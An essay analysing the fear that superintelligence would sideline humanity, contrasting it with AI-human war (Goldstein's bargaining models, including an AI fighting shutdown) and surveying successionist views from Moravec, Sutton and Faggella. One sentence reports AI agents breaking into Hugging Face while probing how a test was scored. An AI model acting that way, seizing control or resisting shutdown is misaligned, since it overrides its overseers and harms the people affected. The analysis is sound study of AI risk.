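# Losing Humanity's Central Role to Superintelligence, and How That Fear Differs from Fear of Conflict

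## What a central role means, and where the worry came from

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, including scientific research and political strategy. Nobody has built one, though several companies have said they intend to. Most public discussion of the danger concerns death or defeat. An AI might fight humans for control (conflict), or it might ruin the conditions they live in while pursuing something else (harmful indifference). Some people worry instead that even if humans survive the arrival of superintelligence, perhaps healthier and richer than before, nothing important will depend on them afterward.

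This worry often comes with a very long view of history. Cosmic evolution is an account of the universe's history as growing complexity, from matter to life, then to minds and the technology they build. The account is flattering so far, since humans are the latest known stage, but it may become less so if machines carry the process into space and humans become a stage somewhere in the middle. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber claims outright that humans will not matter in the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. How people take such a claim depends a good deal on what they already thought humanity's place was, and a "central role" can mean at least four things.

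### Four things humans might lose

Steering means deciding what happens, as a restaurant owner does when she sets the menu and hires the cook. Being needed means contributing what nothing else can. The only doctor on an island is needed, even if he has little say in the island's affairs. Rank means being the most capable, as the strongest player in a chess club is at chess. Moral weight means being among those whose good counts most. A newborn has moral weight in a household, where the adults give up sleep and rearrange their work for the baby even though it decides nothing and can do almost nothing.

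The baby already shows that a person can have one of these roles without the others, and a retired founder shows it more fully. Suppose she handed her engineering firm to her daughter ten years ago and no longer steers it. The firm doesn't need her advice, and several of its younger engineers are better than she ever was. Her family still plans its holidays around her health, and is right to. An army, by contrast, needs its conscripts, but they steer nothing and their good may count for very little with the generals. A mediocre minister can steer a department full of people cleverer than he is.

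Losing one role does not entail losing the others, but it may well make them harder to keep, because in ordinary life the roles support one another. Workers whom an employer needs can strike, which gives them some say in decisions, and others tend to ask people with an outstanding skill to decide things. Humans as a species have held all four roles on Earth for so long that few people had any reason to name them separately.

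Moral weight differs from steering, being needed and rank, which are facts about what someone does or can do. A rival can take over those three simply by being more capable, but that wouldn't reduce humans' moral weight unless capability is what makes a being's good count, which is contested. Humans could lose their special moral weight if new beings came to exist whose good counted as much as theirs or more. Alternatively, whoever held power might stop caring about human good even though it counted as much as ever. Humans would then keep their moral weight, but nobody would act on it. "We wouldn't matter any more" can mean either that what is worth caring about has changed or that someone is wronging humans by disregarding their good.

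### The case of safe sidelining

Sidelining is the loss of a central role without attack or defeat. To judge whether sidelining is bad in itself, and why, we need a case in which nothing else has gone wrong. In one such case, called safe sidelining, humans live long, prosperous lives on Earth while AI decides and does everything else in the universe. Nobody goes hungry, towns have schools and football leagues, and people fall in love and quarrel much as they do now. AI systems settle other stars, carry out whatever science remains and set the direction of events, and no human has a say in any of it or could add anything useful.

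In this case, humans no longer rank first, since a superintelligence by definition surpasses them. They are also no longer needed, at least on any large scale, though a choir may still need its tenor and a child presumably still needs its parents. Nor do they steer events, apart from local matters. The townspeople can elect a mayor because the AI lets them, but they have no control over what happens beyond Earth.

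The case leaves questions of moral weight open. The humans fare well, but this could equally be because the AI gives their good great weight or because maintaining one planet takes very little of its resources. It also leaves open whether the AIs have experiences, and therefore whether anyone else's good is at stake beyond Earth. Two people can disagree about safe sidelining merely because they have assumed different answers to these questions.

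One serious objection is that this case is unrealistic, because humans without power would not stay prosperous for long. But someone who objects to safe sidelining only for this reason fears what could follow from losing a central role, not the loss itself. Someone who would still object if safety were guaranteed thinks that something valuable has been lost even though everyone is comfortable, and needs to explain what it is.

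### Two kinds of anthropocentrism

Anthropocentrism means putting humans at the center, either in a description of the world or in a judgment about value. Descriptive anthropocentrism is a belief about how the world is arranged, such as the belief that the heavens turn around the Earth or that evolution was always heading toward humans. A more recent version is the belief that the far future will always depend on human decisions. Evaluative anthropocentrism is a claim about what matters, such as the claim that a human's good counts for more than the equal good of any other creature.

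A person can hold either view without the other. An astronomer may regard humanity as an accident on a minor planet and still think that one child's pain matters more than anything that happens in Andromeda. A theologian may place humans at the summit of creation and conclude that they owe service to the other animals. If humans were safely sidelined, that would refute the descriptive belief that the future always depends on human decisions. It would not affect the evaluative claim, because facts about who is in charge cannot settle whose good counts most without a further premise.

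People still confuse the two. Some conclude that humans will not matter if they are not in charge. Others are so sure that humans matter most that they cannot believe anything will displace them. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, encountered the second attitude when he argued that machines might think, but the worry about losing humanity's central role is older than computers.

### From Butler's machines to Freud's three blows

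In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became known as a novelist, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, signed "Cellarius". Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the great steamship of his day. He proposed that a mechanical kingdom was now growing up, as the vegetable kingdom had grown from the mineral, and the animal after it. Machines in this kingdom were selected for their usefulness to humans, much as natural selection acts on animals and plants. Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", so humans were no longer the endpoint of evolution in his account.

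The future Butler then described is surprisingly gentle. Humans become the inferior race, and stand to the machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. He thought they would probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state. He expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and assist at the birth of their young. In the terms above, Butler's humans have lost rank and steering but are still needed, which protects them. He saw that this protection might not last, because the machines might in time develop reproductive organs of their own, and people were already working toward this. Safe sidelining is roughly Butler's future, except that the machines no longer need humans.

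The letter is partly a joke, with its remarks on courtship between steam engines, and it is hard to know how much of it Butler meant. Its ending is odd in any case, because he forecasts a comfortable servitude for humans and then calls for "war to the death" against every machine. No machine in the letter has attacked anyone, so humans would be starting the war, and solely because of their loss of supremacy.

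Turing took up the matter nearly ninety years later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of typed conversation. One objection he considered, which he named "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing remarked that few people put it so openly, but that it affects "most of us who think about it at all". He traced it to a wish for humans to be superior to the rest of creation, and ideally *necessarily* superior, since then they could never lose their "commanding position". He expected intellectuals to feel it most, because they prize thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the objection substantial enough to refute, but thought consolation would be more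 suitable and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing's reply is fair as an answer to whether machines can think, because a dreadful outcome can still happen. But the objection also includes the judgment that losing the commanding position would be bad, and Turing answered that part only with a joke. Disliking that loss can still be a good reason for not wanting it.

Turing returned to the dislike the following year, with more sympathy, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on May 15, 1951. Near the end, he turns to what he calls the irrational arguments. People oppose the idea of a thinking machine because they do not like it, and he could see why, since such a machine might think better than we do. Even if people kept these machines in their place by cutting the power whenever it mattered, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly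 humbled". This reverses Butler's arrangement, because humans keep control, at least in the last resort, but lose rank. He added that pigs or rats might in theory supersede us with the same danger and humiliation, and that nobody minds because they have lived beside us for so long without growing much cleverer. On this account, having a superior of any kind would humble us, whether or not it was a machine.

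In the talk, Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that one could hardly tell it from a person. He said that the danger of machines superseding humans, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". He also declined to offer the customary comfort that machines could never imitate some human trait.

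The feeling that Turing described was already part of a well-known story about science. In a 1917 essay, "A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis", Sigmund Freud wrote that research had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus moved the Earth from the center of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans descend from animals. The third blow, according to Freud, came from psychoanalysis, which had found that the conscious self is not master in its own house. Later writers, including the historian Bruce Mazlish, extended the series to machines. The extended story implies that humans can give up another flattering belief about themselves, because they have done so repeatedly without harm.

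The lesson is weaker than it looks, partly because Freud was mistaken in treating the Earth's central position as a sign of human dominance. Dennis Danielson, a historian of literature and science, argued in "The Great Copernican Cliché" (2001) that educated Europeans before Copernicus held nearly the opposite view. In the cosmos they inherited from Aristotle, heavy and corruptible matter sank to the middle, and perfection increased toward the heavens. Dante put Hell inside the Earth, with Satan at the exact center. When Galileo defended a moving Earth in 1610, he presented this as a promotion, since the Earth was no longer the sump where the universe's filth collected. According to Danielson, the story of a humiliating demotion arose only later in the seventeenth century.

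His correction has limits. Many medieval writers who thought the Earth a lowly place also thought God had made the heavens for human benefit, so they were confidently anthropocentric for other reasons, and the correction doesn't weaken Darwin's challenge to that view. It does show that being at the physical center is different from being central in importance, which is easy to forget when the same word is used for both.

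Another problem with adding AI to Freud's list is that his three blows were all discoveries. They corrected beliefs about a position humans had never held, and Copernicus's readers could still do everything after 1543 that they could do before. But humans really have been the most capable species on Earth and have made most of the large decisions here, and a superintelligence would change that. People's recovery from learning unwelcome truths about themselves is therefore limited evidence of how they would bear an actual loss, or how they should judge it.

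Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, reports that the company's Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and it means that a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous. The figure is therefore evidence of how much the work still needs people, and much weaker evidence of who directs it. It is also the company's measurement of itself, and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that an agent built on Claude catalogued the 15,000 tasks behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed with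 an outside check in November. Its researchers estimated, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and their best guess was that AI itself accounted for much of the speedup. They also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

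## How being sidelined differs from being defeated

Conflict, harmful indifference and sidelining can all end with humans no longer in control of the future, which is probably why people confuse them. A fishing village with a good harbor could face any of the three. A neighboring state might attack it to take the harbor. A smelter upstream might poison the river without anyone at the company having thought about the village. Or the region might build its new port farther along the coast, and the villagers might live well on generous pensions while no employer or minister has any reason to consult them again.

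| | Conflict | Harmful indifference | Sidelining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fear | Death, defeat or coercion in a struggle | Death or ruin as a side effect | Living on, perhaps well, while nothing important depends on humans |
| What the AI must want | Something that humans want too, or could deny it | Almost anything, if it gives human welfare too little weight | Almost anything, including human welfare |
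| Humans' part | Enemy | Obstacle | Bystander |
| What would remove the danger | Compatible goals, or a bargain that both sides can trust | An AI that gives human welfare enough weight, or humans who can stop it | Humans keeping important decisions and work, or no AI able to take them over |

An AI would fight us only if it had a fairly specific goal, but it could sideline us while pursuing almost any goal, even a kind one.

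### How a war would start

War is wasteful, so even a war between bitter enemies needs explaining. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein borrows a model that political scientists use for wars between states, drawing on a 1995 article by James Fearon. Two sides, A and B, each want a share of a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys a fraction *d* of it. If A's chance of winning is *p*, fighting is worth an average of *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot, so there is always a peaceful division that both sides prefer to war. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

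The model predicts peace only if both sides roughly agree about the odds. Suppose that each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war, and no division of a pot worth 1 gives both sides that much. Milder overconfidence still leaves room for a deal, since at 60% each side expects only 0.48. Each side also has private information about its own strength, but announcing it wouldn't settle the disagreement, because each has a reason to bluff.

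Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree more than usual about their chances of winning a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win one, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. People who assume that AIs will always be docile may put their own chance of victory at 100% and so see no reason to bargain.

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning may still fight because neither can commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose humans have an 80% chance of winning today but will have only a 5% chance after the AI's next improvement. Fighting destroys a fifth of the pot, and whoever wins today keeps the rest in both periods. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 pots to the humans. If they wait, the AI could give them the entire pot today but leave them only about 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 tomorrow, for a total of 1.04.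 The AI can promise more, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. The humans therefore do better to attack now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Goldstein thinks such shifts in power are likely because AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and AIs may come to improve themselves. An off switch is especially hard to bargain over because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

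*A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot. These commitments might well prevent conflict among AIs, but they would help humans only if humans could check them for themselves. Otherwise, the AIs might settle their disputes with one another and leave humans out of the talks.

Goldstein's remaining worry is how far a war would go once it began. Human enemies have often limited their wars by respecting lines that both sides could recognize, such as a shoreline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side holds back partly because the other could retaliate in kind. But an AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centers may be in the middle of our cities.

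*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents a bleaker model than Goldstein's, partly because the players cannot make a deal. Humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain by fighting humans who trusted it, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would change on its own) is for humans to try to shut it down and for the AI to fight. In both models, war results from the players' incentives and does not require the AI to hate anyone.

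Goldstein says his analysis covers only AIs with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and a model of strategic conflict would be as useless for much stronger ones as it is for people stepping on anthills. The formula supports this limit, because as *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0, the stronger side can expect to gain nearly everything at stake from war, and the weaker side has almost nothing to bargain with. War in this sense is therefore a danger mainly while AIs are near our level. A superintelligence far above it might still destroy us, but we would hardly be important enough to it to be its enemies.

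The remedies for war also differ from the remedies for sidelining. To prevent war, Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, trade backed by property rights for AIs, a territory for them (he suggests Antarctica) and a place for them in democratic politics. Limits on capability would guard against sidelining too. Votes for AIs might make it more likely, because software is easy to copy and a large enough population of AI citizens could win elections and take over the government, leaving humans at peace but no longer in control.

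### The ants' point of view

Jürgen Schmidhuber expects humans not to matter in the spread of intelligence through the cosmos, but he also gives a reason to expect no war. In BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that most beings, from politicians to frogs, are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they share goals and can therefore collaborate or compete. So superintelligent AIs would pay attention to one another and take about as much interest in humans as we take in ants. He adds that we haven't killed all the ants, even though we are smarter than they are.

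In another interview, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says AIs would at first study humans closely, until they understood life and civilization, and would later emigrate to space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He thinks we should fear those who share our goals and have to fight us for them, so our worst enemies are other people, as are our best friends. According to Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*, he spent hours trying to calm Elon Musk by saying that smarter AIs would eventually lose interest in us. People who fear being sidelined are afraid of something very close to that loss of interest.

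This argument gives us some reason not to expect a war, but much less reason to expect that indifference would leave us unharmed. A builder who pours a driveway over an anthill isn't hostile to ants and may not even have noticed them. Schmidhuber concedes in the same interview that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some we never knew existed. The large number of ants elsewhere doesn't help the colony under the driveway, or a species that lived only in a forest someone cleared. Humans are a single species on a single planet, so the survival of ants in general is a poor guide to our chances.

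The argument also assumes that competing wants go with similar minds, but very different animals can want the same thing, as locusts and farmers both want wheat. Goldstein uses the standard point that more power and resources would help an AI achieve almost any final goal. An AI that cared only about proving theorems and had no interest in humans could still want the land and electricity we depend on. Sunlight in space may ease that competition, but the nearest resources are on Earth.

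Schmidhuber and Goldstein have different kinds of similarity in mind, though they seem to contradict each other. Schmidhuber thinks the beings to worry about are those that resemble us in wanting the same things. Goldstein wants to prevent war by making AIs more like humans in how they judge evidence and what they have to lose. An AI could resemble us in its reasoning and vulnerabilities without wanting our farmland, and this would be the safest combination on both accounts.

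AI systems have already caused harm without being in conflict with the people they harmed. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how a test was scored.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, popularized a comparison with gorillas. A few million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to a line that led to humans, and gorillas now have almost no influence over what happens to them. Russell supposes that gorillas, if asked, would say this had not been a good idea. The gorilla problem is the worry that by building something more intelligent than ourselves, we will put ourselves in their place. Envisioning's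 *Gorilla Problem* describes the result as humans "marginalized or endangered", which are two quite different fates.

Gorillas have suffered both harmful indifference and deliberate killing. Farmers and miners take their forests without having anything against them, and hunters kill some of them on purpose, though hardly as rivals for power. Even where gorillas are safe, people decide how much forest they keep and who may visit them. Mountain gorillas, a subspecies in central Africa, have grown to more than a thousand under the protection of rangers and vets. Their position is about as close to safe sidelining as any real animal's. This protection is a fairly good solution to the gorilla problem if the problem is that humans might die out, but if it is that others would decide what happens to us, the rangers are part of the problem, however devoted they are. Gorillas presumably don't mind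 this, but humans in the same position would understand that they no longer controlled their future.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Joe Carlsmith gives what he considers the most succinct argument for AI risk, which is that advanced AIs would be like a second species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He adds that the logic is very far from airtight. The argument also doesn't specify what to be scared of, so a person who fears extermination and a person who fears irrelevance can both accept it without noticing that they disagree.

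### What alignment would leave in place

Alignment here means that an AI wants what is good for us. Achieving it would remove most of the danger of conflict, because the wars Goldstein describes begin with clashing goals. Some danger would remain if people couldn't tell that the AI was aligned and attacked it out of caution, or if it coerced them for their own benefit. Alignment would also remove harmful indifference, since an AI that cared about us would check whether its plans would hurt us, though it could still make honest mistakes.

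Suppose conscientious engineers run a city's water supply, but they are slower than such an AI and make more errors, some of which make children ill. An AI that wants the residents to be healthy has a good reason to run the waterworks itself. The same reasoning applies to surgery and to most of what governments do. At each step the AI acts for our benefit, but by the end we are no longer needed and, very likely, no longer in control. The AI's good intentions lead to this outcome, so we may be safely sidelined if alignment succeeds.

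One reply is that an AI that wanted our good would hold back, because running our own affairs is part of that good. This may be right, but it depends on what is good for people, and someone who thinks health and pleasant company are enough will expect the AI to take over. Holding back would also restore some roles more fully than others. An AI could leave decisions to humans and abide by them, which would give them back some real control. It could not restore their rank without making itself less capable. It could leave work for humans to do, as a parent leaves the table for a child to set, but they would be needed only for as long as the AI chose to stand aside.

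Some people use "alignment" for a different aim, an AI that does what humans tell it to. Obedience would protect people's ability to steer better than benevolence would, at least for whoever gives the orders. But people can give orders without deciding well or even understanding the choice, and those who approve whatever a wiser adviser suggests may be steering in name only. An obedient superintelligence would also still be more intelligent than us. Turing imagined humans keeping this kind of control, with the power to switch the machines off, and still feeling humbled as a species.

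### Fear of AI or fear of descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks most of these fears have little to do with AI. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), he argues that the future was never going to be aligned with us anyway. Human cultures are very plastic, and over the last hundred thousand years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon have very different values from ours, perhaps within our lifetimes, and more power than we have. He thinks the best we could hope for would be to "retire peacefully to some margin" and live off our investments, though even this is far from assured.

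Hanson sees three main differences between this future and one in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and takes over. In the takeover, the AI is made of metal and mathematics, it rises faster, and as a lone victor it is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the material matters much and finds the speed implausible. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the dread partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, "inflamed by our ignorance" of what future AIs will be like.

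One reader objected beneath Hanson's post that everyone dies in the AI takeover. A person can dread that without disliking the future. Hanson answers by asking how sure we are that fast-changing human descendants would spare the generations before them. We have some evidence that they would. Values in many countries have changed enormously over two centuries, and the young have not killed the old, whom they mostly know and often love. That evidence comes from much slower change than Hanson has in mind, but we have no comparable record for AIs.

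Hanson returned to the argument after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that this proves too much, because if training or selection reveals so little about later wants, we should expect any sufficiently changed descendants to kill us, including human ones. A natural reply is that human children inherit much more than a culture. In every culture we know of, they get hungry and lonely, and they depend for years on people who look after them. Hanson thinks culture makes humans nearly as pliable as AIs, a claim that evidence could in principle settle. Even if he is right, showing that human descendants are as dangerous as AIs would give us reason to worry about both.

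In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson claims that AIs are literally our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes our descendants' behavior, including culture, and expects AIs to keep human traits such as laughter, love and law. He argues that fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake, like forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those at home. But what natural selection favors doesn't determine what we should want, and people who use contraception act against it without making any mistake. The comparison with space also assumes part of what is in dispute, since the people who leave Earth are human, and most of us would care about them for the same reasons we care about each other.

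Hanson's diagnosis fits sidelining better than it fits death. Many people who dread safe sidelining would also dread a world where genetically enhanced humans decide everything and ordinary people live comfortably at the margin. If so, their objection isn't really to machines. But the comparison with ordinary descendants leaves out one difference, which is that in safe sidelining people's children and grandchildren never get a turn at running things. When one human generation gives way to the next, the old can expect that turn to come, and many find this easier to accept because they helped prepare their successors.

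## The case for welcoming a successor

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, would deny that machines will replace our children, because he thinks the machines are our children, an idea reflected in the title of his book *Mind Children* (1988). Successionism is the view that AI may or should succeed humanity. Some people who hold it only predict succession, some recommend it, and some would accept human extinction as a consequence.

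In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) describes a "DNA tape" of about a billion bits that controls how each human being is built. Blind evolution took at least three billion years to select those bits. It also produced nervous systems that can learn, which Moravec calls a faster kind of evolution because an animal can store new information in the connections between its cells without waiting for its descendants to mutate. Culture also evolves, and he thinks inventions since the printing press have greatly sped it up. Machines are the latest product of this process. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expects them to become as complex as we are within a century, and eventually "something transcending everything we know". By then, he expects, the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

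Moravec is cheerful about being usurped by machines he sees as our children, though people don't usually call being succeeded by their children usurpation. Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, quotes him in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* as being less alarmed than many because he regards the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". Being usurped also doesn't have to mean dying. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a page about his later book *Robot*, Moravec says the book suggests arrangements for a comfortable human life in a fully automated economy. Such a life would be close to safe sidelining, at least for a while.

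### Becoming the successor

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted Moravec's phrase, but his argument starts from medicine. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) observes that better health care has raised the average human lifespan but left the maximum at about 115 years. Our bodies make more kinds of random error than they can correct, so he expects us to replace failing organs one after another, and finally the brain.

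Minsky thinks the brain needs replacing anyway. The psychologist Thomas Landauer reviewed memory experiments and found that people could not learn and retain more than about two bits per second for long. Someone who kept this up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store about three billion bits, which is less than a compact disc holds. An artificial brain might run a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would seem like a year to it. Minsky says robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children." He argues that we would be making ourselves into machines by replacing ourselves piece by piece, and he sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

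This proposal differs from building a separate species and stepping aside. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile P. Torres, a critic of both ideas, contrasts people who want autonomous AIs to displace humans with people who want to become posthumans, beings with abilities far beyond any human's. Many in the second group strongly object to the first group's plan. Minsky's path lets people keep the control they would lose if an AI displaced them, but only while they remain the same people through the change.

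Torres thinks biological humans would die out either way, because the posthumans would find them useless and would want the resources they consume. This inference is too quick, since people maintain many things they have no use for, such as old churches and old dogs, and whether posthumans would do the same depends on what they cared about. But it does point to a real gap in Minsky's essay, which says little about people who would rather not be upgraded. Minsky met many of them. When he informally polled several audiences about his ideas, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. His scientist friends disagreed, because they had problems that would take centuries to solve. Minsky found the audiences' answer worrying, but it could equally suggest that his future appeals mainly to people who already want what it offers.

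Jürgen Schmidhuber doubts that anyone could take Minsky's path and remain human. In his 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, he predicts that self-replicating robot factories will spread from the asteroid belt through the solar system, then transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and the rest of the reachable universe within billions of years. Some people may hope to join in as uploads, copies of their minds running as software. But he expects AIs to compete in fast-changing ecologies, where a human upload could keep up only by changing "beyond recognition".

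That leaves no significant role for humans, which Schmidhuber says is "OK." He says we should think of ourselves as an important step on the universe's path toward higher complexity, not as the crown of creation. He compares the next step to the invention of life over 3.5 billion years ago and calls it a privilege to witness and contribute to it.

Schmidhuber offers consolation here more than an argument for bringing succession about. The consolation has some merit, because having been an important step remains an achievement whatever happens later, just as a retired founder still founded the firm. It will satisfy people who wanted humanity's existence to have led to something, but it offers less to those who wanted a say in what happens next.

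### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines through reward), has given the most explicit argument that succession will happen. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable for four reasons:

1. No government or organization speaks for the whole of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
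2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step is meant to rule out a collective decision to stop, but countries with no common government agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. Those chemicals had substitutes, and superintelligence would be far more tempting to keep, so the precedent shows only that agreement without a world government is possible. The fourth step fits the history of humans among other animals better than it fits human politics, where very clever people often work for less clever ones. The better comparison probably depends on how far ahead of us the AI is.

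Patel accepted all four steps, but Sutton agrees that they leave open whether succession would be good. He gives separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building one would be a great success in that effort. He also asks us to stop being human-centric and take "the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed entities. Plants and animals, including humans, are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work, as parents do when they have intelligent children. The makers of a designed intelligence would understand it and could therefore alter it deliberately and quickly. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this transition.

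It is doubtful whether present AI systems meet this definition. Engineers design the training process, but they understand only a small part of what happens inside the finished model. In this way, making one is more like having a child than designing a bridge. Patel worried about giving so much power so fast to entities we don't fully understand.

Sutton also says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He finds it curious that something people feel so strongly could be a choice. Patel answered that seeing AIs as kin would not settle whether to welcome them. The Nazis were human, and we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis.

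Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs or the state. He added that how people feel about change depends on how good they think things are now, and that he thinks things are "pretty bad". His point about influence is strong. If a fisherman in Peru has no say today in what the great powers do, it isn't obvious what he personally loses when AIs take over from them. He may lose something indirectly, because governments now depend on people like him for taxes and soldiers, and so sometimes have to listen to them. Sutton's point about the state of the world is weaker. Patel compared the situation to Russia in the early 1900s, where someone could be tired of the tsar and still want to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

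Patel suggested treating AIs as sensible parents treat children, giving them sound values without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there are universal values we can all agree on, but he was willing to teach general principles. He added that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. That condition is hard to reconcile with an earlier talk in which, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he said that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist succession. Some people will resist a change if they are free to refuse it, and their agreement makes no difference to the outcome if succession will happen anyway.

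### The worthy successor and the accelerationists

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly prefer it to humanity as the one to determine the future of life. An AI that merely defeated us would not qualify. In his favorite image, consciousness is a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity is the torch that now carries it. This suggests that a clever system that felt nothing would not qualify either. He asks whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it can take it much farther, with forms of bliss and moral value that we could never dream of.

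In 2022, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He appeals to dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis in physics that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of it. In a passage that Kulveit reproduces, Verdon infers that futures are exponentially more likely if matter in them has adapted to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and convert it into entropy. One goal of e/acc is to help this process along. Verdon writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he doesn't mind whether the intelligence runs on cells or chips. Faggella would want to know what the successor was like before approving of it, whereas Verdon seems to trust the process to produce something good.

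Faggella's idea has found an audience among people who build AI. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes one of his gatherings, an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI could remain just a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. The audience loudly applauded Faggella's own talk, in which he mocked the idea of tying all our moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes".

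Over drinks afterward, the guests wanted different things. Some hoped to enhance humans and keep some version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with us, and then to control both its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said that on the cosmic level he was OK with no humans surviving, because AIs have learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

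Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence shows that it has sympathizers in important places, but not how many. She could name only the keynote speakers, and people who accept an invitation to discuss worthy successors are not a random sample of their colleagues. Attending the event doesn't imply agreement either, as Carson's speech shows.

Some people expect succession without supporting it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big laboratories. He could see no future for humanity after superintelligence except permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. He expects the same outcome as Sutton but, like most of Sutton's critics, does not welcome it.

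### Handing over decisions and handing over experience

Successionists differ about what humans should give up. Control successionism is the view that human judgment should not steer the future. Its mildest form concerns institutions. Governments now have to consist of people, who can be slow and corrupt, and a provably incorruptible AI might make better arrangements possible. Someone can find this attractive and still want a human to check the overall direction. The strongest form holds that humans should not even choose how their own lives go.

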